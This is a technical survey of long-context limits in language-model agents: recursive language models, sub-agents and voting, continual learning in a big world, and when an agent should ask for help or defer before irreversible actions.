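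In an attention layer, the sentences about professions play Faye's part. Each attention head adds up *d* numbers from them, plus one more for the denominator that makes the weights add up to 1. With *H* heads and *p* bits per number, the layer must therefore fail on some questions if:

*H*(*d* + 1)*p* < *n* log₂ *n*

With 64 heads, vectors of 128 numbers and 16 bits per number, the left side is 132,096 bits, so the layer is certain to fail at about 10,000 people. At 20,000 people, it gets at least 18% of questions wrong, averaged over all possible lists. Two lists of 20,000 sentences, at 10 tokens per sentence, take up 400,000 tokens, which fits in the largest current context windows.

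Extra reasoning steps get around this. If the model first writes "John's mother is Helen", the name becomes part of its input, and the next pass can look up Helen directly. One short step is plausibly enough for a single composition, but Peng and colleagues prove that for a sufficiently long chain of lookups, the number of steps a single-layer model must write grows at least in proportion to √(*n*/(*Hdp*)).

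Real models have dozens of layers, and a later layer can use an earlier one's output, so the first proof doesn't apply to them. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the approach to several layers by using a longer sequence of compositions, and *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) proves a similar limit for a single layer of a state-space model, which carries a fixed-size state instead of attending to every token. Peng and colleagues also give an argument for any fixed number of layers. A computer can reproduce one pass of such a model with working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Theorists widely believe that some problems need more memory than that, such as working out whether a document could have reached a particular person through a chain of forwarded emails. This is unproven, and the argument doesn't establish how large the inbox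 must be before a model fails.

Written reasoning eases the limit on calculation but uses up context, because each step stays in the input for the next one. This is why the model that wrote out the cup swaps one at a time ran out of tokens. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes an alternative borrowed from ordinary programming. The model opens a separate context, or frame, to solve a subproblem, then passes only the answer back to the previous frame. It can open further frames while solving the subproblem, and at any moment it reads only the newest open frame.

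### Recursive Language Models, step by step

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, apply this idea to inputs far longer than the context window. Their scaffold doesn't put the user's input into the model's context at all. It works as follows:

1. The scaffold opens a Python session and stores the input there as a variable. The main model, called the root, receives only a description of it, including its length.
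2. The root writes code to inspect the input, for example by printing the opening lines or searching for a word.
3. The code can also send any piece of the input to another model call, with a question, and store the reply in a new variable.
4. The scaffold runs the code and adds the printed output to the root's context, cut short if it is long. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026), which uses the same design, cuts it at 20,000 characters.
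5. The root writes more code until it has an answer, which it can return as text or as the contents of a variable.

In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, GPT-5 was given 1,000 documents totalling 8.3 million tokens and had to find out who had won a beauty pageant at a town festival named after a stew. It guessed some likely names, searched for them, and found a promising document, which it passed to a second model that returned a name. GPT-5 made two more calls to check the name, then gave the correct answer, at a total cost of 8 cents.

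Because the code makes the calls, the root can put them in a loop. An agent that has to write out every assignment itself can delegate only as many parts as it has room to describe. With a loop, a few lines of code can pass 5,000 emails to smaller calls in batches of 100. The answer can also be longer than the model could write itself. In one run, the program assembled a list of 10,731 pairs from the results of smaller calls.

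### Which tasks benefit

The May 2026 revision of the paper compares this method with several others. BrowseComp-Plus asks questions whose answers require facts from a few documents among 1,000. In the version of OOLONG used here, the input is a long list of questions, and the model has to work out what kind each one is (about a place, a person, a number and so on) and combine the results. OOLONG-Pairs uses the same material but asks for every pair of users that meets some condition, such as both having asked about a place or a number. The table gives scores for GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini handling the recursive method's sub-calls:

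| Method | BrowseComp-Plus (6–11 million tokens) | OOLONG (131,000 tokens) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Retrieval agent | 51.0 | 38.0 | 24.7 |
| Compaction agent | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Coding agent (OpenCode), input in a file | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive method, no sub-calls | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive method, one level of sub-calls | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
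| Recursive method, up to three levels | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The retrieval agent had a search tool only for BrowseComp-Plus, so its other two scores don't measure retrieval. The first column gives the percentage of correct answers, and the last gives an F1 score, which penalises both missing pairs and wrong ones.

The compaction agent's scores of 70.5 and 0.1 need explaining. *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?* (Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two reasons a long text can make a task hard. Scope is how much of the text the task requires, and dispersion is how hard that part is to find. The paper's examples use the Wikipedia article on New York City. Asking for the city's population has small scope and low dispersion. Counting the syllables in the article has large scope but low dispersion, because every syllable counts and none is hard to find. Asking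 what makes the city prominent in the world has large scope and high dispersion.

BrowseComp-Plus has small scope and high dispersion. The compaction agent knew the question while it was summarising, so it could drop most of the 1,000 documents without losing anything relevant. OOLONG-Pairs has large scope. Nearly every line affects the answer, so a summary that drops lines will miss pairs. Zhang and colleagues make this argument against compaction in general, saying it assumes that the agent can safely forget some early details.

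The argument is sound, but the score of 0.1 is poor evidence for it. An OOLONG-Pairs input of 32,000 tokens takes up about an eighth of GPT-5's 272,000-token window, so the agent probably had no need to compact anything. GPT-5 also scored 0.1 when given the full text, so the main obstacle must have been classifying every line, matching the users and writing out a very long list of pairs. Scope doesn't fully capture that work, because OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs both require almost every line, but doubling the number of lines roughly doubles the work in OOLONG and quadruples it in OOLONG-Pairs.

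The comparison also shows that storing the input outside the context accounts for much of the gain. On BrowseComp-Plus, an ordinary coding agent that could search the documents in a file did slightly better than the recursive method. Sub-calls matter more when the model has to understand every line, because code alone can only look for keywords. Allowing one level of sub-calls raised the OOLONG score from 36.0 to 56.0. Deeper levels helped further on OOLONG-Pairs, although that test has only 20 questions.

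Adding levels of sub-calls can also reduce accuracy. With Qwen3-Coder, the OOLONG score fell from 48.0 with one level to 26.0 with two. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to programming errors, which Qwen3-Coder makes often and which can occur at every level. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, found a similar pattern when repeating the experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. One level improved accuracy on complex reasoning, but a second level reduced it. For simple searches, using the method at all reduced accuracy. In one comparison, the running time rose from 3.6 seconds to 344.5.

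Costs are also hard to predict. Zhang and colleagues found that the median GPT-5 run cost less than giving the model the whole input, but the average run cost more because some runs kept calling models without finding an answer. Qwen3-Coder sometimes made thousands of calls for a simple task until the researchers added a warning to its instructions. Training may help. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples from unrelated tasks, the small model Qwen3-8B improved by a median of 28% and ran more than three times as fast. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach agents when and how to delegate, and reports that they can then handle tasks larger than their context window and much harder than those they trained on.

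Another option is to leave less of the memory management to the model. *LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026) describes a deterministic memory system that builds on the recursive approach. In the developers' own comparison, their coding agent, Volt, scored higher than Claude Code on OOLONG at every length from 32,000 to 1 million tokens, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the model.

### Context folding and sub-agents

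An agent can also divide work as it discovers it, even when there is no long input to split at the start. In Sun, Lu and colleagues' *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025), the agent opens a branch for a subtask and closes the branch when the subtask is finished. The scaffold then removes the intermediate steps and keeps a short summary of the outcome. To find out what a plumber charged, an email agent might read forty messages (16,000 tokens) in a branch and carry forward one sentence with the date and the amount.

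Folding resembles compaction, except that the agent always does it at the end of a piece of work. On research and software tasks, Sun and colleagues' agent matched or beat agents that kept their full history, with an active context one tenth the size. It also did significantly better than agents that relied on summaries. This agrees with the evidence that the timing of a summary matters, although Sun and colleagues also trained their agent to divide tasks well.

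That training is difficult because most actions change the environment, but a summary changes what the agent will later observe. As the agent learns to write different summaries, the inputs to its later decisions also change, which violates a standard assumption of reinforcement learning. *FoldAct* (Shao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by computing separate training signals for summaries and for other actions, and by penalising differences between the agent's behaviour with the summarised context and with the full one.

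A sub-agent usually starts with a new context that contains only its assignment, which keeps each context short. It may also run at the same time as others, which saves time. But it has only the information the main agent has given it, so if the owner of the inbox has said to wait before deleting anything, the main agent must copy that instruction into every assignment.

### The dispute over parallel agents

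In June 2025, Anthropic and Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, published opposing advice on sub-agents. Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent splits a question among several sub-agents that search in parallel. On Anthropic's internal test, Claude Opus 4 leading a group of Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents did 90.2% better than Claude Opus 4 alone. Anthropic said this was because separate contexts let the system explore more material than one agent could hold.

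Cognition argued in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* that multi-agent systems are fragile because every action involves decisions that nobody writes down. In its example, a request for a copy of the game Flappy Bird is split between sub-agents. One builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and another builds a bird that moves in the wrong way. Neither disobeys its instructions, but the main agent has to combine two pieces that don't belong together. Cognition therefore recommended a single agent that works through the task in order and sees everything done so far, compressing the history when the task gets too long.

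The two companies disagreed less than their advice suggests. Anthropic said that parallel agents suit tasks with many independent parts, and that most coding has fewer of these than research does. Its system also used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, so some of the gain may have come from using more computation, which a single agent could also do. Five agents can safely classify 1,000 emails each, but if they also answer them, two agents may promise the same afternoon to different people.

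Later results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that an agent can divide a task with dependent parts if it passes the right information between them. LongCoT-mini consists of long problems in which one subproblem's answer feeds into the next. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of them alone and 50.6% with the recursive method. Its score rose from 53.6% to 86.7% in logic and from 36.6% to 93.0% in chess, but fell from 26.0% to 5.6% in mathematics and from 40.4% to 11.0% in computer science.

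Zhang and colleagues then gave the model detailed instructions for dividing the problems. It had to list the subproblems and their dependencies, copy each question word for word, and solve only those whose inputs were ready. It also had to check every answer before including it in the prompt for a later subproblem. The overall score rose to 65.6%, with mathematics at 32.0% and computer science at 46.0%. Similar instructions lowered the score of the plain model, which had no programming environment, to 28.6%, so the instructions weren't enough without a way to keep the parts separate.

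This supports Cognition's diagnosis more than its remedy. The sub-calls never received the whole problem, but they received every earlier result that affected their part. However, people wrote the instructions for this benchmark, and its problems have dependencies that a model can list in advance. The unwritten choices in Cognition's example, such as the visual style of a game, are harder to list because the main agent may not detect that it has left anything undecided.

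### How errors accumulate

Dividing a task creates more places where it can go wrong. If every step is 99.9% reliable and a single mistake ruins the result, the chance of completing 1,000 steps is:

0.999^1000 ≈ 37%

Small steps also make mistakes easier to correct. Suppose the scaffold runs each step three times and takes the majority answer. A step then fails only if at least two attempts are wrong. If the attempts are independent, the probability of that is about 3 × 0.001², or three in a million. The chance of completing all 1,000 steps rises to about 99.7%. Over a million steps it would be only 5%, so a longer task needs more votes per step.

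Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested this approach on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model, GPT-4.1-mini, received a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The scaffold kept sampling answers for a step until one was *k* votes ahead of every other. If each attempt is correct with probability *p* and all the wrong attempts agree on one alternative, the chance that the right answer wins is:

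1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

If each vote is 99.9% reliable, requiring a lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance of completing the puzzle without an error, and requiring a lead of three raises that chance to 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues required three, and the system made every move correctly.

Voting works best when the parts are very small. If each call had to produce 10,000 moves instead of one, two attempts would rarely agree on all of them, and by Meyerson and colleagues' formula the expected cost would be more than 10,000 times higher.

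The calculation depends on the errors being independent. To check this, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 steps and found none that went wrong both times. This rules out strong dependence but not weak dependence. At an error rate of one in 1,000, each run would contain about ten errors, and independent runs would almost never share one.

The full run was a more sensitive test, and it showed that the errors weren't fully independent. If they had been, the first two votes would both have been wrong on only one or two of the million steps. This happened on far more steps when the scaffold accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding those answers made it less common but didn't eliminate it. One step took 18 rounds of voting for no obvious reason.

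The system still solved the puzzle, but voting is much less reliable when the attempts share even a small fraction of their errors. In the 1,000-step example, if one error in ten affects all three attempts, the chance of success falls from 99.7% to about 90%, and adding more votes barely helps. If the model is more likely to choose a particular wrong answer than the right one, extra votes make that wrong answer more likely to win.

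The Towers of Hanoi is also unusually easy to divide. The position of 20 disks on three pegs takes only 32 bits to record, so a short prompt could give each call everything it needed, without the record of up to a million earlier moves. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and defined the steps in advance. They describe the experiment as testing execution rather than insight, and leave open whether some important problems can't be divided into steps that a model can handle, or whether finding such a division would be impractical. In early trials on multiplying large numbers, they also had models propose divisions and vote on them, with promising results.

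If the main agent managing an inbox forgot to pass on the order to wait, all three sub-agents voting on an email would lack that instruction. They could independently decide to delete the email, and the vote would be unanimous despite the error.

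## Continuing to learn when the world is too large to master

The rules of the Towers of Hanoi never change, so a strategy that works will keep working, but an inbox changes as its owner changes jobs, new people write to her, and senders who mattered last year stop mattering. Supporters of continual learning hold that an agent too small to learn everything should keep learning for as long as it runs, so that it uses its limited capacity on the part of the world it is in now. However, *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025) points out that developers typically train an agent, stop its learning, and then deploy it with a fixed policy.

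### The big world hypothesis

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton named this view in *The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which holds that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. The agent can't perceive the whole state of the world or represent the best action for every state, so it has to rely on approximations and keep adapting them. In a talk summarised in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), Javed argued that such an agent could not represent the best policy even with infinite data, and that algorithms that work well for very large models can fail in this setting. He favoured algorithms that need little computation and learn continually.

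*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives two reasons why the world may remain too large for an agent to model fully, even as computers become more powerful. More computing power lets an agent sense the world in finer detail, which gives it more to model. It also lets other people deploy more complex agents, which are part of the first agent's environment. For example, if an email agent doubles in size, the agents writing to it may have doubled too.

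The opposing view is that many problems have a simple solution, which a large enough model can find and represent. For example, a few numbers are enough to predict a planet's position centuries ahead. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis, according to which large models trained on different data converge on the same representation of reality. If that representation is compact, a big enough model might eventually have little left to learn.

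Opponents can accept that an agent must adapt but deny that its weights (its learned parameters) have to change. *Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, describes how GPT-3 solved many kinds of problem after seeing a few examples in its prompt, without further training. It had learned during training to adapt from context. An email agent could learn its owner's preferences in the same way, but only if its context includes them, so the problems of context length, summaries and retrieval return.

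### Tracking and converging

A learner converges if it settles on one solution, and tracks if it keeps adjusting to recent experience. A learner with a single weight, *w*, is enough to show the difference. At each step it predicts *w*, sees a target *z*, and updates:

*w*(new) = *w*(old) + α(*z* − *w*(old))

The step size, α, determines how far the weight *w* moves towards the latest target. Suppose the target is +1 for 100 steps, then −1 for 100 steps, and so on. The best fixed weight is 0, which has a squared error of 1 on every step. If the step size shrinks so that *w* is the average of all past targets, *w* also ends up near 0.

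With a constant step size of 0.1, *w* is almost exactly +1 when the target switches to −1, so the first error is 2. Each update removes a tenth of the remaining error. The squared errors (4, 3.24, 2.62 and so on) add up to 4/(1 − 0.81), or about 21. Over 100 steps, that averages 0.21 per step, about a fifth of the squared error of the best fixed weight.

Tracking doesn't always help. The table adds two variations, one in which random noise with a variance of 1 obscures each target, and one in which every target is +1 or −1 at random:

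| Learner | Blocks of 100 | Blocks with noise | Random targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight of 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Step size 0.1 | 0.21 | 1.26 | 1.05 |
| Step size 1 | 0.04 | 2.04 | 2.00 |

A step size of 1 copies the last target. That works best when the targets are noise-free and change rarely, but when they are noisy it does slightly worse than never learning. When past targets don't help predict the next one, any tracking adds error.

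*On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (Sutton, Koop and Silver, 2007) showed that tracking can help even in a world whose rules are fixed, although researchers had often assumed that it matters only when the world itself changes. In the paper's Black and White problem, an agent wanders at random around a ring of squares, half in one continuous black stretch and half in a white one, and has to predict the colour of the square it is on. Over a long walk, black and white are equally common, so the best fixed prediction for a one-weight learner is a 50% chance of each. A learner that tracks does better, because the square it is on is usually the same colour as the last one.

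They found the same in 5×5 Go. Both players evaluated positions with the same kind of simple formula, but one fixed its weights before the game and the other kept adjusting them to the current position through simulated play. The second player won more often. Its advantage came partly from the extra computation it did during each game, but an agent that stops learning still gives up that advantage.

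Both results depend on the agent being small. If the one-weight learner had a second input identifying the current block, a fixed pair of weights would predict every target perfectly. An agent that knew its position on the ring could memorise the colours. Tracking makes up for what the agent can't represent, so it helps less as the agent grows, unless the world is so large that something relevant is always missing.

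Tracking exploits what Koop (2008), in *Investigating Experience*, calls temporal coherence, the tendency of experience to stay consistent over short periods. She distinguishes forgetting by interference, in which new experience overwrites old, from spontaneous forgetting, in which old experience fades with time, and finds that both can improve an agent's accuracy. An agent can also learn its own step size. In both Koop's thesis and the 2007 paper, learning the step size made a large difference when experience was coherent and a small one when it wasn't.

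### What a small agent can guarantee

*Tracking* concerns how an agent uses its capacity, but not how well a small agent can do in the end. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, by Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, proves a guarantee for an environment of any complexity. Their agent sorts every history into one of a fixed number of situations and learns a value for each action in each situation by trial and error. They compare its long-run average reward with the best that any policy could achieve, including policies that consult the full history. The shortfall is at most:

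4 × distortion

Distortion has the same role here as ε had for merged states. It is the largest difference in an action's optimal value between two histories that the agent treats as the same situation, over all sufficiently long planning horizons. A distortion of 0.05 guarantees an average reward within 0.2 of the best possible. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, a distortion above 0.25 gives no guarantee.

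Some earlier methods can have a loss equal to the distortion multiplied by the averaging time, which is how long a policy must run before its average reward becomes clear. With an averaging time of 100 and a distortion of 0.005, they can lose about 0.5, whereas the new agent loses at most 0.02. The new agent's bound can't be improved much, because in some environments even the best policy based on the agent's situations falls short by the full distortion.

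The time the agent needs to learn depends on the number of situations and actions and on the averaging time of the best policy it can represent, but not on how complex the environment is. But even with no distortion, the bound on the average shortfall shrinks only in proportion to one over the fifth root of time, so halving it takes 32 times as long.

Dong and colleagues illustrate the idea with a service station that earns $1 per customer and can work slowly for free or quickly for $0.50 per step. Slow service hurts its reputation, which depends on the longest wait among the last dozen customers, so fewer people come. Their agent records only whether a customer is present. Two simpler agents never discovered that fast service pays, because they either assumed that the arrival rate was fixed or tried fast service too rarely to see its effect. Their agent improved its earnings without representing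 the station's reputation.

However, the agent could not have learned to record that reputation, because its rule for sorting histories is fixed from the start, like the abstractions discussed earlier. More experience will not reduce the distortion this rule causes. In the basic version of the algorithm, the step size also shrinks each time the agent tries an action in a given situation. The theorem therefore shows that a small agent can manage in a big world, but it does not show that the agent has to keep tracking.

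### Testing whether an agent needs to keep learning

A world is big in Javed and Sutton's sense if enlarging the agent always helps and stopping its learning always hurts. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* argues that the usual tests of continual learning have neither property in the right form. In one of them, Permuted MNIST, a network must recognise handwritten digits whose pixels have been scrambled, with a new scramble for each task. The changes are abrupt and artificial, and beyond a certain size, enlarging the network helps little. Researchers also often score the network on how well it remembers every earlier scramble, which an agent in the real world would rarely need to do.

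A subtler problem is that a new scramble would surprise even an agent with unlimited memory, since nothing in its history could have revealed it. In a big world, an agent may have to keep learning only because it couldn't retain what it had already seen. The paper therefore defines change relative to the agent. A world is non-stationary for an agent if new observations continue to provide information about the future that the agent's state doesn't contain.

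For the effect of capacity, the paper asks that the smallest achievable error fall as a power of the capacity, *c*:

error ∝ 1/*c*^*k*

Multiplying the agent's capacity by ten cuts the error to a tenth if *k* is 1 and to about a third if *k* is one half, however large the agent already is. The paper also requires that the best agent of any finite capacity never stop learning. This rules out a fair coin's history and any other history in which every observation is equally informative, because the agent would gain nothing by replacing old observations with new ones.

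The paper proposes predicting Rule 110 as an example. In Rule 110, each cell in a row is black or white, and its next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Although the rule is tiny, the row can carry out any computation, and the agent sees only part of it. In a small experiment, the error fell as the network got deeper, roughly as the power law requires. Rule 110 also complicates the dispute between the two views, because a world with very simple rules can still be too large for an agent to predict.

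### An agent computed inside its environment

These definitions limit the agent from outside by capping its information. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) object that such a cap is hard to measure in real networks and doesn't account for the gains from making them bigger. They instead derive a limit from the fact that an agent is part of its world.

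Conway's Game of Life is an example of a world too large for any agent to master. It is an infinite grid in which each cell turns black or white according to its eight neighbours. The grid can simulate any computer program, so it can simulate an agent. The agent occupies a finite patch of cells, which hold its memory, inputs and outputs, and the grid's rules carry out its computation. A larger patch can hold a larger agent, but the grid is infinite, so every agent is smaller than its world and some patterns of behaviour will always be beyond it.

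An agent also needs a goal that makes good use of its limited capacity. Lewandowski and colleagues propose interactivity, which they define using algorithmic complexity. The complexity *K* of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Interactivity is:

*K*(future behaviour) − *K*(future behaviour, given past behaviour)

An agent that always deletes the next email has almost no interactivity, because a very short program describes its future behaviour. An agent that decides by tossing a coin 1,000 times has complex future behaviour, which takes about 1,000 bits to describe, but its past doesn't help to predict that behaviour, so its interactivity is also close to zero. Interactivity is high only when behaviour is complex but can be predicted from past experience. The maximum interactivity an agent can reach depends on its capacity.

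High interactivity doesn't guarantee useful behaviour. An agent that stored 1,000 random bits and kept replaying them would score close to 1,000 on interactivity without learning anything about its world. Lewandowski and colleagues themselves describe the link between interactivity and adaptability as speculative.

Algorithmic complexity also can't be computed in general, so their experiments use prediction errors instead. The agent predicts its own future behaviour twice, once with a predictor frozen in its current state and once with one that keeps learning. Interactivity is the amount by which learning reduces the squared error. They prove that an agent maximising this quantity does worse if it stops learning. This follows largely from the definition, since a predictor that stops learning is identical to the frozen one and scores zero.

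The experiment shows how hard this goal is for real networks. The agent observed only its own actions and had to keep producing behaviour that its predictor could learn but hadn't yet learned. A deep network with ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative, collapsed and produced actions with no predictable structure. A deep linear network kept producing learnable behaviour in the form of a slowly changing wave. Making it wider helped a little, and making it deeper helped a lot. But linear networks can represent only simple relationships, so they are not a practical replacement for nonlinear ones in most tasks. The predictor was also linear, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to other agents.

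### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

*The Need for a Big World Simulator* proves that a limited agent's prediction error has two parts, forgetting and implasticity. Forgetting is information about the future that was in the agent's old state but is in neither its new state nor its latest observation, as when an email agent loses an earlier order to wait. Implasticity is useful information in the latest observation that the agent fails to take in, as when the email agent ignores a new order to wait. Losing information that has no bearing on the future does not add to the error.

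The one-weight learner keeps learning new targets at the same speed, but it forgets everything it learned before. Each time the target returns to +1, the learner accumulates another 21 units of squared error, no matter how often it has seen that target. A learner that remembered both targets could switch after one mistake, with a squared error of 4. Neural networks forget for a similar reason, because new training changes weights that old skills depend on. Researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting.

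For a long time, work on continual learning concentrated on forgetting. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, published in *Nature* in 2024, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues drew attention to another problem, which is that networks can become worse at learning new tasks. They trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring the network to tell two kinds of image apart. In results they released in 2023, accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early in the series to 77% on the 2,000th task, about the level of a linear network.

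One cause is that a ReLU unit can die. If its input is negative for every example, it always outputs zero, and ordinary training gives it no signal to change. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, repeatedly resets a few of the least useful units to new random values. This preserved the networks' ability to learn through thousands of tasks. The collapse that Lewandowski and colleagues observed in 2025 suggests that the problem still affects standard nonlinear networks when they must adapt indefinitely.

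*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared how much language models lose of their old abilities when they learn a new task through reinforcement learning or through training on example answers. Models trained with reinforcement learning forgot less, even when both methods taught the new task equally well. The forgetting depended on how far training had moved the model's outputs on the new task, measured by the KL divergence between the original and trained models. Reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to the model's existing behaviour because it reinforces answers the model already sometimes gives.

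### Writing context into a model's weights

A language model that could learn during use wouldn't need to keep everything in its context. Full retraining takes a lot of compute, so developers often train a low-rank adapter, or LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to add to them. For a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers, a rank-16 adapter has two smaller matrices with 262,144 numbers in total, about 0.4% as many as the original.

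Training a model on a text doesn't ensure that it can use what the text says. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about short passages without showing it the passages. It got 32.7% right before training and only 33.5% after training on the passages alone. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to write its own study notes, mostly lists of implications, and trained it on those as well. That raised the score to 47.0%, slightly higher than with notes written by GPT-4.1. But when the model was trained on one passage after another, it gradually got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

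Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, reduced this kind of loss by changing fewer weights. Their model includes a large table of memory slots and reads only a few for each token. Training on a new fact updates only the slots that the model uses heavily for that fact and seldom for ordinary text. After the model learned a set of new facts, its score on a standard set of older questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% for full training and 71% for LoRA. All three methods taught the new facts equally well.

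A model can also learn continuously as it reads. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) gave a transformer a short attention window and updated some of its weights as it read, training it to predict each next token. They had chosen starting weights from which such training works well. With 3 billion parameters, the model gained as much from a longer context as a model with full attention did, and at 128,000 tokens it ran 2.7 times faster. Full attention was still far better at finding a particular detail hidden in a long text. The weights have limited capacity, and training on next-token prediction does little to make the model store a string that appears only once.

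Another method avoids training when the model is used. In *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026), Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues trained a second network to read a document and produce an adapter for the main model in one pass. With the adapter, the main model scored almost perfectly on a needle-in-a-haystack test with documents more than four times as long as its context window. This shows that an adapter can hold a specific fact, although the second network had been trained on needles of the same kind.

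If an agent stored an order to wait in its weights, the order would survive every compaction. But the agent's owner couldn't open a file to check that the order was there, and if she later withdrew it, the agent would need more training to unlearn it. An agent that trained on its inbox would also learn from everyone who wrote to it, including people who wanted it to delete emails it should keep.

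## Pausing, asking for help or handing over

An agent that keeps learning still has to act before it has learned enough, and some of its mistakes will be permanent. Supporters of asking for help say an agent shouldn't act alone when it can't represent what is at stake, especially when an error couldn't be reversed. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, argue that trial and error is unsuitable in such cases, because a self-driving car can't make up for a crash, however well it drives afterwards. They suggest that agents recognise unfamiliar situations and ask a person for guidance.

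When an agent instead hands over the whole decision, to a person or a more capable system, engineers call it escalation.

### When a question is worth its cost

A question costs the person's time, and a wrong action costs whatever damage it does. An agent should therefore ask when:

probability of error × cost of an error > cost of asking

Suppose wrongly deleting an email counts as a loss of 100 and asking a question counts as a loss of 2. The agent should ask whenever the probability of error is above 2%. If it proposes to delete 5,000 emails, and the probability of error is 0.1% for 4,500 of them and 10% for the other 500, deleting everything without asking has an expected loss of 5,450. The expected loss is 10,000 if it asks about every email and 1,450 if it asks only about the 500 doubtful ones.

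Irreversibility matters because it makes errors more harmful. If the owner can easily restore deleted emails, a mistake might cause a loss of only 1. Asking a question that causes a loss of 2 would then never be worthwhile, however uncertain the agent was.

The agent relies on its own estimate of the probability, which may be wrong. If the true probability is 50% but the agent estimates 1%, it deletes the email at an expected loss of 50, compared with 2 for asking. Overestimating is less harmful because a needless question wastes at most 2. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that a constant bias shifts the effective threshold by the same amount, and that a larger bias leads to greater losses. An agent that always underestimates its chance of error by 3 percentage points won't ask until the true chance exceeds 5%.

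The rule so far assumes the helper is always right. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, also counts the helper's errors. If the helper is wrong 1% of the time, asking has an expected loss of 2 for the question plus 1 for the remaining risk, so the threshold rises to 3%.

An agent can also learn from past cases when to hand over. David Madras and colleagues proposed a method called learning to defer in 2018, and Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag developed it further in 2020. It trains a model and its rule for handing over together, which can help because the best model to pair with an expert isn't always the most accurate one on its own.

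Suppose 60% of emails are newsletters and 40% are legal. Model A sorts 90% of each kind correctly, while model B sorts 99% of the newsletters but only 60% of the legal emails correctly. Alone, A is 90% accurate overall and B is 83% accurate. If a lawyer who is right 95% of the time takes the legal emails, overall accuracy rises to 92% with A and 97% with B. A small model can therefore use its limited capacity for the cases it won't hand over. But it learns which cases to hand over from examples, which may not include the kind of email that causes trouble later.

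### Assuming the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that can avoid a danger even if its designers don't know how to specify it. The agent considers many possible models of the world and updates their probabilities as it observes. It takes the most probable models, in order, until their total probability exceeds a level β. It then scores each plan by its lowest expected reward in any of those models, and follows the plan with the highest score.

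Suppose an email agent has three models, with probabilities of 90%, 7% and 3%, and mass deletion is harmless in the first two but ruinous in the third. With β at 95%, the first two are enough because they total 97%, so the agent ignores the third and may delete. With β at 98%, it has to include the third, and mass deletion gets the lowest possible score.

The agent can also let a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe, choose the action. If every plan scores zero, the agent defers. Otherwise it draws one model of the world and one of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and defers if, under those models, the mentor would beat the agent's own best score by more than a random margin. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability of deferring falls to zero.

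Cohen and Hutter's main safety result concerns any event that has never happened, such as the permanent loss of a protected email. The probability that the agent, acting without the mentor, ever causes it for the first time is at most:

(1 − β) / (*c* × *w*)

Here *w* is the probability the agent initially assigns to the true model of the world. The proof uses a copy of that model in which all reward stops once the event happens, and *c* is the copy's initial probability divided by *w*. The two models make identical predictions until the event happens, so no evidence before then can count against the copy. A sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps considering the copy, and any plan that would immediately cause the event scores zero.

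The required pessimism can be extreme. If *w* is 1% and *c* is 10%, a 99% guarantee needs a β of at least 99.999%. Cohen and Hutter note that working under the mentor for a period could raise *w* in practice. The agent can also outperform its mentor. In their example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and one worth ½, and the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time.

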